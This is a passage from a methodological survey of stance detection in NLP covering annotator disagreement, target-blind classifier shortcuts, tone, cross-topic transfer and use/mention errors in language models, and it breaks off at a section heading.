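In *ConStance*, Joseph, Friedland and colleagues (2017) tested how much labels depend on background information. They took 562 political tweets from the 2016 American election campaign, each by a different registered Democrat or Republican, and asked crowd workers whether the author supported Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton. Each tweet appeared in six versions with different information about its author, and at least three workers labelled each version.

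To see which labels were most useful, they trained a classifier on the majority labels from each version and tested it on 318 other users. They had worked out those users' stances themselves from everything they could find, including full Twitter timelines and voter records.

| Shown with the tweet | Agreement among workers | Classifier's average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Name and picture | 0.83 | 0.68 |
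| Name, picture and profile description | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Two previous tweets | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Two previous political tweets | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Registered party | 0.88 | 0.68 |

The average share of workers who chose the majority label was high within each version. Agreement across versions was poor, and all six majority labels matched for only 43% of the tweets. One author tweeted before a debate, "Hoping to hear an adult conversation." Supporters of either candidate could have written that, but the author's profile mentions enjoying Hillary Clinton and progressive politics.

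Joseph and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to all the labels. It jointly estimates each user's true stance, how each kind of context distorts the labels, and the further errors each worker adds. With no context, an ideal worker looking at a tweet by a Trump supporter would choose Trump about 65% of the time and neutral about 35%, and would almost never choose Clinton. Missing information therefore mostly leads workers to choose neutral. When workers saw the user's registered party, they instead chose a candidate too often for users estimated to be neutral. Joseph and colleagues read 90 tweets whose labels differed between versions, and concluded that workers who saw the party often went wrong because they paid too little attention to the text.

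Party registration tied for the highest agreement partly because workers were agreeing about the registration itself. A classifier trained on all six sets of labels with the model's corrections reached an F1 of 0.77, compared with 0.71 for the best classifier without the corrections.

Whether more context improves a label depends on the definition of endorsement. Joseph and colleagues treat stance as a stable property of the user, so a worker who correctly finds no stance in a tweet is still wrong if the user supports Trump. That worker would be right if the label measured only the position expressed in the tweet. An annotator labeling expressed position needs the context that readers would have had, such as the post being replied to or the account that published the text, but not the author's voter record. For measuring private attitudes, earlier posts were the most useful context in this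 experiment.

### Why annotators disagree

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, sorts the causes of disagreement into those in the data, the task and the annotators. For stance, slightly finer divisions help because each cause has its own remedy.

The simplest cause of disagreement is a mistake. Annotators get tired, misread a word or click too fast because they are paid by the item. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. If the mistakes are random, adding annotators will cancel them out.

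Adding annotators won't make up for missing information, but showing them the source will. Ten people who don't know whether the mayor's claim (b) comes from a newspaper or the mayor's campaign page will guess, and a hundred people will guess in the same proportions.

When guidelines are vague, annotators have to make up their own rules. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of labelling the word "Berlin" in "Berlin decided ...". If the guidelines don't explain how to label a city name that stands for a government, one annotator will call it a place and another an organisation, without either being careless. In stance annotation, the most common gap in the guidelines is whether praise for one effect of a policy counts as support for the policy.

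Some texts are ambiguous however good the guidelines are. Khurana and colleagues give the example "Wow, they are such a great community", which may be sincere or sarcastic. Context might resolve the ambiguity, but an isolated post often has none.

Lastly, readers can understand a text the same way and still judge it differently, which Khurana and colleagues call polyphony. Readers agree on what "I hate boomers" means, but differ on whether an age group can be a target of hate speech. Similarly, two people may agree on what (g) means but differ on whether someone who thinks a policy is badly designed can be in favour of it.

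The causes also interact. Xu and Jurgens point out that a text can be clear under one task and ambiguous under another. Example (b) is clear to annotators labeling the mayor's view, and becomes contentious only when they are asked for the view of "the text".

### Human label variation

For most of the history of language processing, researchers treated disagreement as noise around a single correct label and removed it by majority vote. In 2022, Barbara Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for cases where several labels are plausible. According to Khurana and colleagues, she avoided the word "disagreement" because it could imply that at least one annotator is wrong. Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski had made a similar case in 2019. Xu and Jurgens cite their work for the view that disagreement in many subjective tasks reflects several legitimate readings rather than annotation errors,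 and Khurana and colleagues cite it as showing that textual entailment depends partly on personal interpretation. This matters for stance detection because Burnham's definition of the task relies on judgments of entailment.

Sentence (c), "The car ban will save lives", may well show this sort of variation. Suppose six of ten annotators label it favor and four label it neutral.

The majority label for (c) is favor. It gives a classifier one answer to learn and an analyst one text to count, but it hides the four dissenters, so (c) looks the same as a sentence on which all ten annotators agreed. The label also depends on who is on the panel. Most datasets have far fewer than ten annotators per text, and of the 120 possible panels of three drawn from these ten, 80 would return favor and 40 would return neutral. Under Mohammad and colleagues' 60% rule, (c) would just qualify as favor, and with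 one fewer vote for favor it would have been dropped from the dataset.

The label distribution is 0.6 favor, 0.4 neutral and 0 against. The zero is informative, because nobody took the author for an opponent. A sarcastic sentence that split annotators six to four between favor and against would have the same majority label and be a much more dangerous text to count. The distribution also allows a finer comparison of classifiers. Suppose that for (c), classifier A gives favor a probability of 0.95 and neutral 0.05, while classifier B gives 0.6 and 0.4. Against the majority label, both are correct. One way to score them against the distribution is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

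- A: (|0.95 − 0.6| + |0.05 − 0.4|) / 2 = 0.35
- B: (|0.6 − 0.6| + |0.4 − 0.4|) / 2 = 0

B is better here, because it is as unsure as the readers were.

The choice also affects totals. If 100 sentences each split the annotators as (c) did, majority labels give 100 texts in favor, and distributions give 60 in favor and 40 neutral. Neither total is an estimate of how many of the 100 authors support the ban. The 0.6 is the share of annotators who inferred support, and all ten read the same words, so the true number of supporters could be 95 or 40.

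The distribution doesn't record the annotators' reasons either. Perhaps the four who chose neutral wanted an explicit statement of support, while the six were willing to infer it. Researchers can find out by asking separately whether the author asserts the benefit in his or her own voice and whether this amounts to support. If all ten say yes to the first question and split on the second, the guidelines didn't specify whether to use the explicit-support or the reader-inference definition. The researcher should choose one and ask again, because an average over annotators applying different definitions measures neither. If the split persists after everyone has the reader-inference definition, it is real variation among readers and worth keeping.

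### Keeping individual labels, and finding the mistakes

Researchers who keep every annotator's label, instead of reducing the labels to one, call their approach perspectivism. Khurana and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which several perspectives matter only during annotation, from a strong form, in which the model's output also reflects them. Some models learn a separate predictor for each annotator on top of a shared representation of the text. Others represent both the text and the annotator as lists of numbers and predict the label from the two. In Xu and Jurgens's notation, these models estimate p(y | h, e), the probability that an annotator with representation e gives label y to a text with representation h. This second design works with thousands of annotators who have each labelled only a few texts, and it lets a researcher assemble a hypothetical jury and predict its votes.

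There is little direct evidence for stance. *Multi-Perspective Stance Detection* (Muscato, Bushipaka and colleagues, 2024) used about 1,060 web documents on controversial topics, each labelled by three crowd workers, whose kappa was only 0.35. The best classifier trained on majority labels had an F1 of 40.5, and the best one trained on individual labels had 50.2. The researchers scored both against majority labels, so the experiment did not test whether the second model captures different perspectives. Each document also appeared three times in the individual-label training set but only once in the majority-label set. With four passes over the data, the individual-label model got three times as many training steps, which could explain some or all of the improvement in models this weak.

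Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, ran a more informative test on a related task. An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion, and (c) works like one when readers supply the conclusion "so we should have it". Five annotators had judged whether each of 1,482 tweets about vaccination or immigration contained an enthymeme. Every model that Pastor and Oostdijk fine-tuned to predict the majority verdict plateaued at an F1 of about 0.67, whatever the amount of data or type of label. They then built a model that predicts how many of the five annotators will say yes. It estimates which way readers lean and how confident it is in that estimate. Its F1 matched theirs, and its predicted votes were closer to the real ones. The tweets that divided readers tended to combine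 reported speech with evaluation, as the scornful question (f) does and the mayor's claim (b) nearly does.

The main objection to perspectivism is that some variation in labels is just error, and a model trained on every label will learn the errors too. For example, an annotator who labels (b) as favor, after reading instructions to label only the author's own position, has attributed the mayor's opinion to the reporter, which is a mistake rather than a different perspective.

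Dawid and Skene's 1979 method for handling annotator errors assumes that each text has one true label. It estimates how often each annotator confuses one label with another, and gives less weight to those who make frequent errors. This is reasonable for (b), where the definition settles the answer. For (c), it would count the four neutral voters as less reliable, because it assumes that at most one group can be right. A recent variant estimates a separate true label for each group of annotators, so it can keep a minority reading while still giving careless individuals less weight. However, it requires specifying the relevant groups, which are hard to guess. Xu and Jurgens report that age, gender and politics affect labels in some tasks, such as judging toxicity, but do not consistently explain differences in less socially charged ones.

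Other checks need no model:

- Give annotators some of the same texts again a few weeks later. Someone who labels (c) neutral both times probably means it.
- Look for a pattern across texts. Annotators who want explicit support should also label (e), "The car ban will ruin the shops", neutral.
- Ask for a one-line reason. "It says to sign the petition" is a reason for (d) and shows that the annotator who gave it for (c) was looking at the wrong sentence.
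- Mix in texts whose answer is beyond dispute. Mohammad and colleagues labelled about 5% of their tweets in advance and shut out any annotator whose accuracy on these fell below 70%.

The last method also taught annotators how the researchers read such cases, because the platform told them at once when they got one of the prepared tweets wrong. If the prepared tweets include contestable ones, the check will raise agreement by training annotators out of disagreements it should preserve.

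### High agreement on the wrong thing

Agreement shows that annotators are applying the same rule, but that rule may have little to do with endorsement. For example, most of the agreement may come from judging whether the texts share a topic. Hanselowski and colleagues had five people label 200 pairs from the Fake News Challenge and got a kappa of 0.686, which most researchers would accept. When they ignored the unrelated class, kappa fell to 0.218.

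The overall figure can be misleading. Suppose two annotators label 100 pairs, 73 of them unrelated. They identify all the unrelated pairs, and for the other 27 they choose at random among agree, disagree and discuss. They will agree on about 9 of the 27, and so on 82 of the 100. Given how often they use each label, they would agree on about 56 by chance. Kappa is then (0.82 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), or 0.59. That is higher than the figure for Mawqif-XT, even though these annotators guessed the stance of every related pair.

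Instructions can also lead annotators to agree on something other than the position the writer expressed. Without SemEval-2016's rule about echoes, more annotators would probably have labelled sentences like (b) neutral. Agreement on those sentences might have fallen, but the labels would have been closer to the writer's expressed position.

Mohanty, Sabadyn and colleagues (2026) collected 246,229 articles about the war in Ukraine for *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage*. Two people checked a sample of 150 stance labels and agreed on 86% of them, with a kappa of 0.77. Their guidelines told them to label implicit stances, including those conveyed by "selective vocabulary", and to label both purely descriptive and ambiguous texts "none". One published example, labeled as favoring Ukraine, reports that Russia "has failed to capture Kyiv or Kharkiv" and suffered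 heavy losses against a Ukraine stronger than its allies expected. The remark about Ukraine's strength is a kind of praise, but a reporter with no sympathy for Ukraine could have written the whole sentence as a fair summary of the fighting. Mohanty and colleagues then averaged a language model's stance labels by country to show how supportive of Ukraine each nation's media were. If those labels follow this example, the averages will rise whenever Ukraine does well on the battlefield and newspapers report it accurately.

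Researchers can detect the Fake News Challenge problem by recomputing agreement without the unrelated texts. No agreement statistic will reveal a problem like the one in the Ukraine example, because the annotators followed the guidelines. To find it, someone has to read a sample of the texts labelled favor and check whether the writers meet the definition of endorsement.

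## Classifiers that predict stance without using the target

A stance label records the relation between a text u and a target t, but in most training data certain words, or a certain tone, occur mainly with one label. A classifier can therefore score well by reproducing annotators' labels from the text alone, as f(u) instead of f(t, u), without learning that relation.

Suppose a researcher trains a classifier on posts about the car ban, and nearly every post containing "ruin" is labeled "against". The classifier will correctly label (e), "The car ban will ruin the shops", as "against". If the researcher then changes the target to "keeping the city centre open to cars", the correct label for (e) becomes "favor". A classifier that has learned only which label goes with "ruin" will still return "against".

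Researchers can measure how well this shortcut works by training a target-blind model, which receives the texts and labels but not the targets. The model must give a text the same label for every target, so it does badly if the same texts recur with different targets and labels. Most benchmarks, however, pair each text with a single target. WT–WT, the set of tweets about company mergers, has 51,284 tweet–merger pairs made from 50,210 different tweets. A target-blind model could get at least one pair right for every tweet, so in principle it could reach 97.9% accuracy.

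### The test on Twitter benchmarks

In *tWT–WT*, Kaushal, Saha and Ganguly (2021) trained two copies of a BERT language model adapted to tweets. One received only the tweet, and the other received the tweet followed by the target. They trained both on three of the four healthcare mergers in the WT–WT dataset, tested them on the fourth, and repeated this for each merger. Both models had an average macro-F1 of 0.720. The dataset's estimate for human experts was 0.736, and random guessing scored 0.230. The two models' scores differed by at most 0.006 on any healthcare merger, and the tweet-only model beat the human estimate on two of the four.

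Five other sets of tweets gave similar macro-F1 scores:

| Benchmark | Target-blind | Target-aware | Always the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| WT–WT, healthcare mergers | 0.720 | 0.720 | 0.151 |
| SemEval-2016, five targets | 0.675 | 0.695 | 0.243 |
| Pairs of American politicians | 0.654 | 0.657 | 0.197 |
| RumourEval 2017 | 0.543 | 0.543 | 0.213 |
| RumourEval 2019 | 0.577 | 0.604 | 0.223 |
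| Encryption debate | 0.778 | 0.755 | 0.464 |

Including the target never added more than 0.027. It could not have helped on the encryption debate dataset, where the target is the same in every example. The same is true for any classifier trained on texts about a single policy. On SemEval-2016, the target-blind model could often have inferred the target from the text, since a tweet about scripture is unlikely to come from the Hillary Clinton set.

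To find out what the target-blind model might be using on WT–WT, Kaushal and colleagues looked for the words most closely associated with each label. Their measure was pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

If "block" occurred in 20% of the refute tweets and 5% of all tweets, the ratio would be 4 and the PMI (log base 2) would be 2. In the real data, "block" occurs in 21.8% of the refute tweets about healthcare mergers. "Approve" and "approves" are typical of support tweets, "healthcare" of comment tweets, and "stocks" and "bid" of tweets unrelated to the merger.

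Some of these words are good evidence. A tweet about a court blocking a merger casts doubt on whether it will happen, which is what "refute" means in WT–WT. But the word alone doesn't show which merger is in doubt. One tweet reports that analysts think the Aetna–Humana deal probable and the Anthem–Cigna deal unlikely. The correct labels are support for the first and refute for the second, so a target-blind model has to get at least one wrong. It rarely loses accuracy this way, because only about 2% of the tweets in WT–WT are labelled for more than one target.

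The fifth merger in WT–WT, between Disney and Fox, was a harder test. After training on all four healthcare mergers, the target-blind model scored 0.347 and the target-aware model 0.433, compared with 0.201 for guessing. The cues from the healthcare mergers evidently did not transfer well, and seeing the target helped in this case.

### Rebuilding the data so that the target matters

Kaushal and colleagues then expanded WT–WT into a new dataset, in which the words of a tweet no longer give away its label. They did this in three steps:

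1. They gave each merger a negated target, meaning that the merger will not happen. A tweet that supports the merger refutes the negated target, and the reverse. A tweet about "discord" between Anthem and Cigna, which has the label refute for their merger, gets the label support for its negation.
2. They took each tweet that had one labelled merger and any label except unrelated, and paired it with a different merger under the label unrelated. A tweet about what Disney could do with *Avatar* if it bought Fox is a comment on that deal and unrelated to Anthem and Cigna.
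3. They copied half of the comment pairs and three quarters of the unrelated pairs to the negated targets, keeping the labels. Otherwise a negated target would have occurred only with support and refute, and a model could have learned that instead.

After the first two steps, a supportive tweet occurs with three targets and three different labels. A target-blind model gives it one label throughout and so gets at most one of the three right. On the four healthcare mergers, Kaushal and colleagues retrained their models in the same rotation as before:

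| Model | Average macro-F1, rebuilt data |
|---|---|
| Target-aware BERT | 0.510 |
| SiamNet | 0.312 |
| Target-blind BERT | 0.264 |
| TAN | 0.258 |
| Random guessing | 0.222 |

The data were designed to make a model without the target do badly, so the scores of the models that do receive the target are more informative. TAN has a special mechanism for picking out the parts of a text that bear on the target, but it did no better than a model without the target. An earlier analysis had also found that TAN made no use of the target. BERT did learn to use the target once the data required it, though imperfectly.

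The new task is harder in its own right, so the fall in target-aware BERT's score from 0.720 to 0.510 does not measure how much of the old score came from shortcuts. A rule, rather than an annotator, labelled more than half of the 111,596 pairs, and "the merger will not happen" is an odd target. The new task can also still be partly solved by topic matching, since about half the pairs are labelled "unrelated" and a model can recognise many of these by checking whether the tweet and the target name the same companies. The negated targets test stance better because negation changes the label but not the companies. Swapping targets is also a useful test on other datasets.

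### Replies that carry their stance alone

Kaushal and colleagues treat the success of target-blind models as a sign of "spurious cues" in the data. Li and Scarton (2023), in *Can We Identify Stance Without Target Arguments?*, respond that in some data the text alone is enough to identify the stance. They studied the Twitter part of RumourEval 2019, where the target is a rumour in a source tweet and the texts are replies to it. Two annotators read replies without the source tweet, judged whether they needed it, and guessed each reply's stance. If the guess was wrong, Li and Scarton counted the reply as needing the rumour. The annotators agreed on 72.5% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.565.

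In the test set, annotators could recognise 72% of denials without seeing the rumour, compared with 30% of queries, 13% of supporting replies and none of the sampled comments. The denials include replies such as "Fake news" and "This is false", which show that the writer rejects a claim even if the reader doesn't know what the claim is. A target-blind model that labels these replies as denials therefore gives the same label a person would. Most of the supporting replies that can be recognised on their own are retweets or quotations that repeat enough of the context.

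Li and Scarton scored models with F2, a variant of F1 that weights recall more heavily than precision, and gave extra weight to the support and deny labels. Their target-blind model scored 0.477 overall, and an otherwise similar target-aware model scored 0.435. The target-blind model did well almost only on replies whose stance is clear without the rumour. It scored 0.894 on denials that are clear without the rumour and 0.206 on denials that are not.

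They also tested whether the target-aware model was really using the target. At test time they replaced the source tweet with a blank, or with a source tweet about a different rumour, and counted how many predictions stayed the same. For the replies that people could not judge without the rumour, the results were:

| Label | Unchanged with a blank source | Unchanged with the wrong source |
|---|---|---|
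| Support | 40.3% | 54.1% |
| Deny | 69.9% | 82.9% |
| Query | 98.7% | 93.6% |
| Comment | 85.7% | 90.9% |

A reply about a plane crash is still a comment when the rumour is about a flood, so predictions in the comment row should be stable. The problem is the deny row, where the correct stance depends on the rumour, yet more than four in five predictions stayed the same when the reply was paired with the wrong one. Only the predictions for supporting replies changed much with the target.

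To discourage this shortcut, Li and Scarton first trained a target-blind model, then trained a target-aware one in which each example counted in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the target-blind model assigned to the correct label. A reply with p = 0.9 counts for 0.1, and one with p = 0.2 counts for 0.8. Together with a change to how the model compares the reply with its source, this raised the overall score to 0.510. On replies that need the rumour, the target-aware model scored 0.396, compared with 0.346 for the target-blind model. The score on denials that need the rumour hardly improved, from 0.206 to 0.211.

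All seven sentences about the car ban name their target, so a target-blind model could in principle label them all correctly. A model can also make full use of the target and still label the mayor's claim (b) as favor. Comparing target-blind and target-aware scores shows whether the target affects the output, but not whether the model distinguishes an author's view from a view the author reports.

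### Tone is a poor substitute for stance

The most natural shortcut is a text's tone, since people tend to write warmly about what they support. Mohammad and colleagues measured the upper limit of what this shortcut could achieve on their 2016 tweets, which people had labeled for both sentiment and stance. They considered a hypothetical system that was given every tweet's true sentiment. For each target, it mapped positive tweets to favor and negative ones to against, or the reverse, whichever scored better. A real sentiment classifier would make mistakes and would not have the better mapping in advance.

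Averaged over the five targets, this ideal system scored 53.1 out of 100. Always choosing the most common label scored 40.1, and a simple model trained on short sequences of words and letters scored 58.0. Adding features from sentiment word lists to that model lowered its score to 56.4. Tone was a reasonable guide to views on atheism (65.8) and Hillary Clinton (62.2), but on climate change the ideal system scored 34.3, worse than always choosing the most common label (42.1).

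Part of the difficulty is that about a third of the 2016 tweets express an opinion about someone or something other than the target. "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup" is positive about Bush, and it is good evidence that its author opposes Donald Trump. Opinions about something else appear in 5% of the tweets that favor the target and 27% of those that oppose it. The word-based model, with an added feature for whether the tweet mentions the target, scored 62.5 on tweets with an opinion about the target and 37.9 on tweets with an opinion about something else.

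Aldayel and Magdy measured the association between sentiment and stance labels in the same data with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for complete association. They got 0.12 and concluded that sentiment and stance are independent. That conclusion is too strong because the figure pools all five targets. Suppose positive tweets always favored action on climate change and always opposed atheism. Tone would then predict stance perfectly for each target, but in a pooled table with equal numbers the opposite patterns would cancel out, giving a V of 0. The results for the ideal system show that tone does carry information about stance on some targets, though not the same information for all of them.

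On some subjects, tone doesn't help predict stance even within a single target, because both sides are angry. In 2018, the US Senate held hearings on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court after a woman accused him of sexual assault. His supporters wrote furiously about the accusation and the delay, and his opponents about the prospect of his confirmation. Protest movements raise the same problem, because their supporters usually write about a grievance in negative terms.

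Language models can also take this shortcut. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were biased towards predicting support when a text was positive and opposition when it was negative, and that a warning in the prompt did little to correct this.

### Moving to a new topic

A classifier that relies on words associated with a label on one topic should perform worse on another. Researchers test this by holding a topic out of training. In *Is Stance Detection Topic-Independent and Cross-topic Generalizable?*, Reuver, Verberne and colleagues (2021) repeated a 2019 experiment of this kind on 25,492 sentences from 400 web texts about eight controversial topics. Each sentence was an argument for the topic, an argument against it, or no argument. They trained BERT on seven topics and tested it on the eighth,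 doing this for each topic in turn with ten random seeds. For comparison, they trained a much simpler model that uses only weighted word counts.

| Held-out topic | Word counts | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 0.515 | 0.530 |
| Abortion | 0.463 | 0.533 |
| Death penalty | 0.482 | 0.562 |
| Marijuana legalisation | 0.323 | 0.607 |
| Nuclear energy | 0.598 | 0.660 |
| Minimum wage | 0.615 | 0.670 |
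| School uniforms | 0.576 | 0.678 |
| Cloning | 0.585 | 0.693 |

BERT's average macro-F1 was 0.617, very close to the original 0.613. Labelling every sentence "no argument" would score about 0.24, so BERT had clearly learned something that transfers. But on gun control it barely beat the word-count classifier. Its average lead was 0.10 across all eight topics, but 0.07 without marijuana legalisation. A larger version of BERT was less stable. In five of the ten runs, it labelled every sentence on one topic "no argument", and the topic differed from run to run.

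The averages also hide that, on held-out topics, BERT usually detected arguments but often got their side wrong. Its F1 for "no argument" was around 0.80 on every topic. Its scores for the two stances were much lower, and some fell below 0.50 on abortion, gun control and the death penalty. When abortion was the held-out topic, BERT labelled 44% of the arguments for abortion as against it and only 33% correctly.

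Reuver and colleagues trace many of these errors to arguments that change sides between topics. The claim that innocent people will die supports gun control but opposes abortion and the death penalty. BERT labelled "Mentally ill patients may be put to death" as an argument for the death penalty. The words that identify a stance also change with the topic. When they trained the word-count model on abortion alone, "babies" and "conception" counted as signs of opposition and "reproductive" and "mother" as signs of support. Hardly any of these words were among the strongest cues when they trained it on all eight topics. They suspect that BERT, too, relies more on topic-specific words than on words used in arguments generally.

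WT–WT fits this pattern. A model trained on three healthcare mergers did well on a fourth because news about one healthcare merger reads much like news about another, but it did badly on the merger of Disney and Fox. So a researcher who wants to use a published classifier on the car ban can't rely on its average score for unseen topics. Its accuracy might be similar to its accuracy on cloning or on gun control, and the only way to find out is to label some texts about the car ban by hand.

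### What this means for current language models

All the classifiers above except GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 learned from labelled examples in a benchmark. Researchers now often skip this step and prompt a general-purpose model with the text and target. This removes one source of the problem, because a model that hasn't trained on WT–WT's labels can't have learned from them that "bid" tends to appear in that dataset's unrelated tweets. The model can still rely on tone, or on what people who use certain words usually think.

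There is very little direct evidence on whether the target affects these models' answers. Li and Scarton tested this with an assistant built on LLaMA, a model now several generations old. It scored 0.256 when given only the reply and 0.419 when also given the source tweet. The gain was larger on replies that people could judge alone, where the score rose from 0.319 to 0.685, than on replies that need the rumour, where it rose from 0.227 to 0.318. The overall gain therefore may not show that the model was relating the reply to the source tweet. The tweet may mainly have made clear to the model that the reply was a response to a claim.

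Comparable tests of models from 2025 and 2026 seem to be very rare or nonexistent. Li and colleagues put the target in every prompt when they tested GPT-5.6 on VAST, so its score doesn't show how well it would have done without one. Beck, Yazdani and colleagues (2026) came a little closer in *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media*, where they tested four open models, including Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS, and added a short description of the target to prompts that already named it. Macro-F1 rose by an average of 5.1 points on SemEval-2016 and 3.5 on WT–WT, but it did not rise on a set of German tweets about Covid measures. Information about the target in the prompt therefore makes some difference to the labels, but the gain might come from the background knowledge that the description supplies.

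Material about the target can also influence a model too much. *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?* (2025) tested eight models with added passages from Wikipedia or the web. Beck and colleagues report that macro-F1 fell by as much as 27.9 points because the models tended to adopt the stance of the added passage. If a researcher adds an enthusiastic article about car bans to the prompt, the model might label the council notice (a) as favor.

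Deleting the target from a prompt is not a clean test either, because a capable model can often guess it. Given only "The car ban will save lives", a model will presumably judge the author's stance on the car ban. In *Can Large Language Models Address Open-Target Stance Detection?* (2025), models from the GPT, Gemini, Llama and Mistral families had to name the target before giving the stance. They did better than an earlier system that chose from a fixed list, but struggled when the text did not state the target. A more demanding test is to keep the text and change the target, using texts like the tweet about Aetna and Anthem, where the correct label changes too. *LASTIST* (2025) reports that high-quality datasets with several labelled targets are scarce, and that most are in English.

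## Reported, quoted and rejected views labelled as the author's own

Even a classifier that makes full use of the target can attribute somebody else's view to the author. It might label both (b), "The mayor says the car ban will save lives", and (f), "'Save lives'? The car ban only moves the traffic", as supporting the ban, although (b) only reports the mayor's claim and (f) quotes it to reject it.

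### Use, mention and commitment

Philosophers of language distinguish using a word from mentioning it. Someone who writes "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas" to talk about fruit, while someone who writes "'Bananas' has 7 letters" mentions it to talk about the word itself. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, also count attributed language as mention, as in "Dan said 'Bananas'". In this broad sense, the writers of (b) and (f) both mention the claim that the ban will save lives, while the writer of (c), a plain assertion, uses it. Quotation marks show the mention in (f), but (b) has none, and people often leave them out online.

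An author can mention a claim and endorse it at the same time, as in "As the mayor rightly says, the car ban will save lives". An author can also use words without meaning them, as in a sarcastic "Sure, the car ban will save lives". So we also need to know the author's commitment, which is how far the author presents a claim as true.

Murzaku and Rambow (2025), in *Zero-Shot Belief*, illustrate this with the sentence "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers". The author asserts only that the company said so. The company asserts that the phasing-out is happening, and on that the author's commitment is unknown. Trurit Inc. is a nested source, meaning one whose view reaches readers through the author. Sources can nest more deeply, as in "The mayor says that doctors expect the ban to save lives". The same analysis of (b) and (f) gives:

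| Sentence | Source | Claim | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trurit Inc. | Author | The company said it | True |
| | Author | The company is phasing out routers | Unknown |
| | Trurit Inc. | The company is phasing out routers | True |
| (b) | Author | The mayor says it | True |
| | Author | The ban will save lives | Unknown |
| | The mayor | The ban will save lives | Asserted, as a prediction |
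| (f) | Author | The ban only moves the traffic | True |
| | Author | The ban will save lives | Rejected |
| | An unnamed supporter | The ban will save lives | Asserted |

"Unknown" means the text doesn't commit the author either way, though the author may still have a firm opinion. Example (f) is harder to analyse than (b) because it has no reporting verb and doesn't name the supporter, so readers have to work out from the quotation marks and question mark that somebody else made the claim.

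### Rebuttals taken for the claims they answer

Gligorić and colleagues measured how often language models confuse use and mention in counterspeech, which means replies to hate speech or misinformation. They collected 1,826 pairs of a harmful statement and a reply to it. Experts wrote the replies to hate speech, while the replies to misinformation are a mix of real social media posts and texts by recruited participants. In one pair, a post calls the Covid vaccine an experimental gene therapy, and the reply begins "The claim that the vaccine is an experimental gene therapy is inaccurate." The longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averages 3.44 words. The researchers checked by hand that the statements use the harmful language and the replies mention it.

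They then set two tasks. In one, a model decided whether a text used the hateful or misleading language or only mentioned it. In the other, it decided whether the text was itself hate speech or misinformation. The correct answers for every reply were "mention" and "not harmful". The prompts defined the options, and the model could answer only A or B.

| Task | Model | Wrong on rebuttals | Wrong on the original statements |
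|---|---|---|---|
| Use or mention, hate speech | GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.4% |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.8% | 20.0% |
| Use or mention, misinformation | GPT-4 | 23.4% | 3.9% |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.1% | 49.8% |
| Harmful or not, hate speech | GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| Harmful or not, misinformation | GPT-4 | 10.2% | 8.0% |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.1% | 13.9% |

GPT-4 had the lowest average error on both tasks, but it mislabelled about one in five rebuttals as the kind of language they were rebutting. GPT-3.5 Turbo made this mistake less often, but only because it answered "mention" more often, including for half of the genuine misinformation. Older classifiers built for these tasks did worse. Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer, flagged 20.0% of the rebuttals of hate speech and missed 36.7% of the hateful statements. A fake-news classifier labelled 97.9% of the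 rebuttals as misinformation, so it was flagging almost everything. The hate-speech figures are imprecise, and GPT-4's 8.9% has a margin of error of 5 points either way.

GPT-4's two errors, taking mention for use and labelling rebuttals harmful, tend to fall on the same texts, as they would if the first caused the second. GPT-4 labelled as harmful 15.8% of the rebuttals it had mistaken for use, compared with 4.5% of those it had recognised as mention. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the figures were 28.3% and 14.4%. This doesn't prove that one error causes the other, since an obscurely worded rebuttal could produce both. GPT-4 also gave the right label to most of the rebuttals it had mistaken for use.

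A similar mistake is especially harmful in stance detection. A classifier that labels the mayor's claim (b) "favor" counts one false supporter. If it labels (f) "favor", it counts a false supporter and also misses a real opponent.

### Topic words, tone and quotation marks

GPT-4 mislabelled rebuttals of hate speech as harmful much more often when the hatred was aimed at some groups than at others. Its error rate was 12% for Jewish people, 9% for people of colour, 5% for Muslims and 1% for women. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that mentioning some groups makes the model more likely to choose the label "hate speech", whatever the author's purpose.

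For misinformation, the researchers compared the words in rebuttals that GPT-4 mislabelled with those in rebuttals it labelled correctly. "Vaccine", "gene", "therapy" and "mRNA" were more common in the mislabelled rebuttals, and "fake", "lying" and "misleading" were more common in the correctly labelled ones. The word most strongly associated with a mislabelled rebuttal was "please". GPT-4 was apparently more reliable when people called a claim a lie than when they politely corrected it. The comparison can't fully separate tone from topic, because the polite corrections may mostly have been about vaccines. The researchers suspect that safety training against health disinformation made the model more sensitive to vaccine terms, but they did not test this.

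If tone matters in this way, a classifier may mislabel (f), because its author never calls the claim false and the only signs of rejection are the punctuation and the word "only".

GPT-4's false alarms were more common in rebuttals that contained quotation marks, even though the marks indicate that the words belong to someone else. For hate speech the rates were 28.6% with quotation marks and 7.2% without, and for misinformation 25.0% and 9.8%. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people who quote verbatim tend to repeat more severe language. The samples were tiny, though. The percentages fit two errors in seven quoting rebuttals of hate speech, and five in 20 for misinformation. The hate-speech difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The safest conclusion is that quotation marks did not protect a text from mislabelling.

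### Putting the distinction in the prompt

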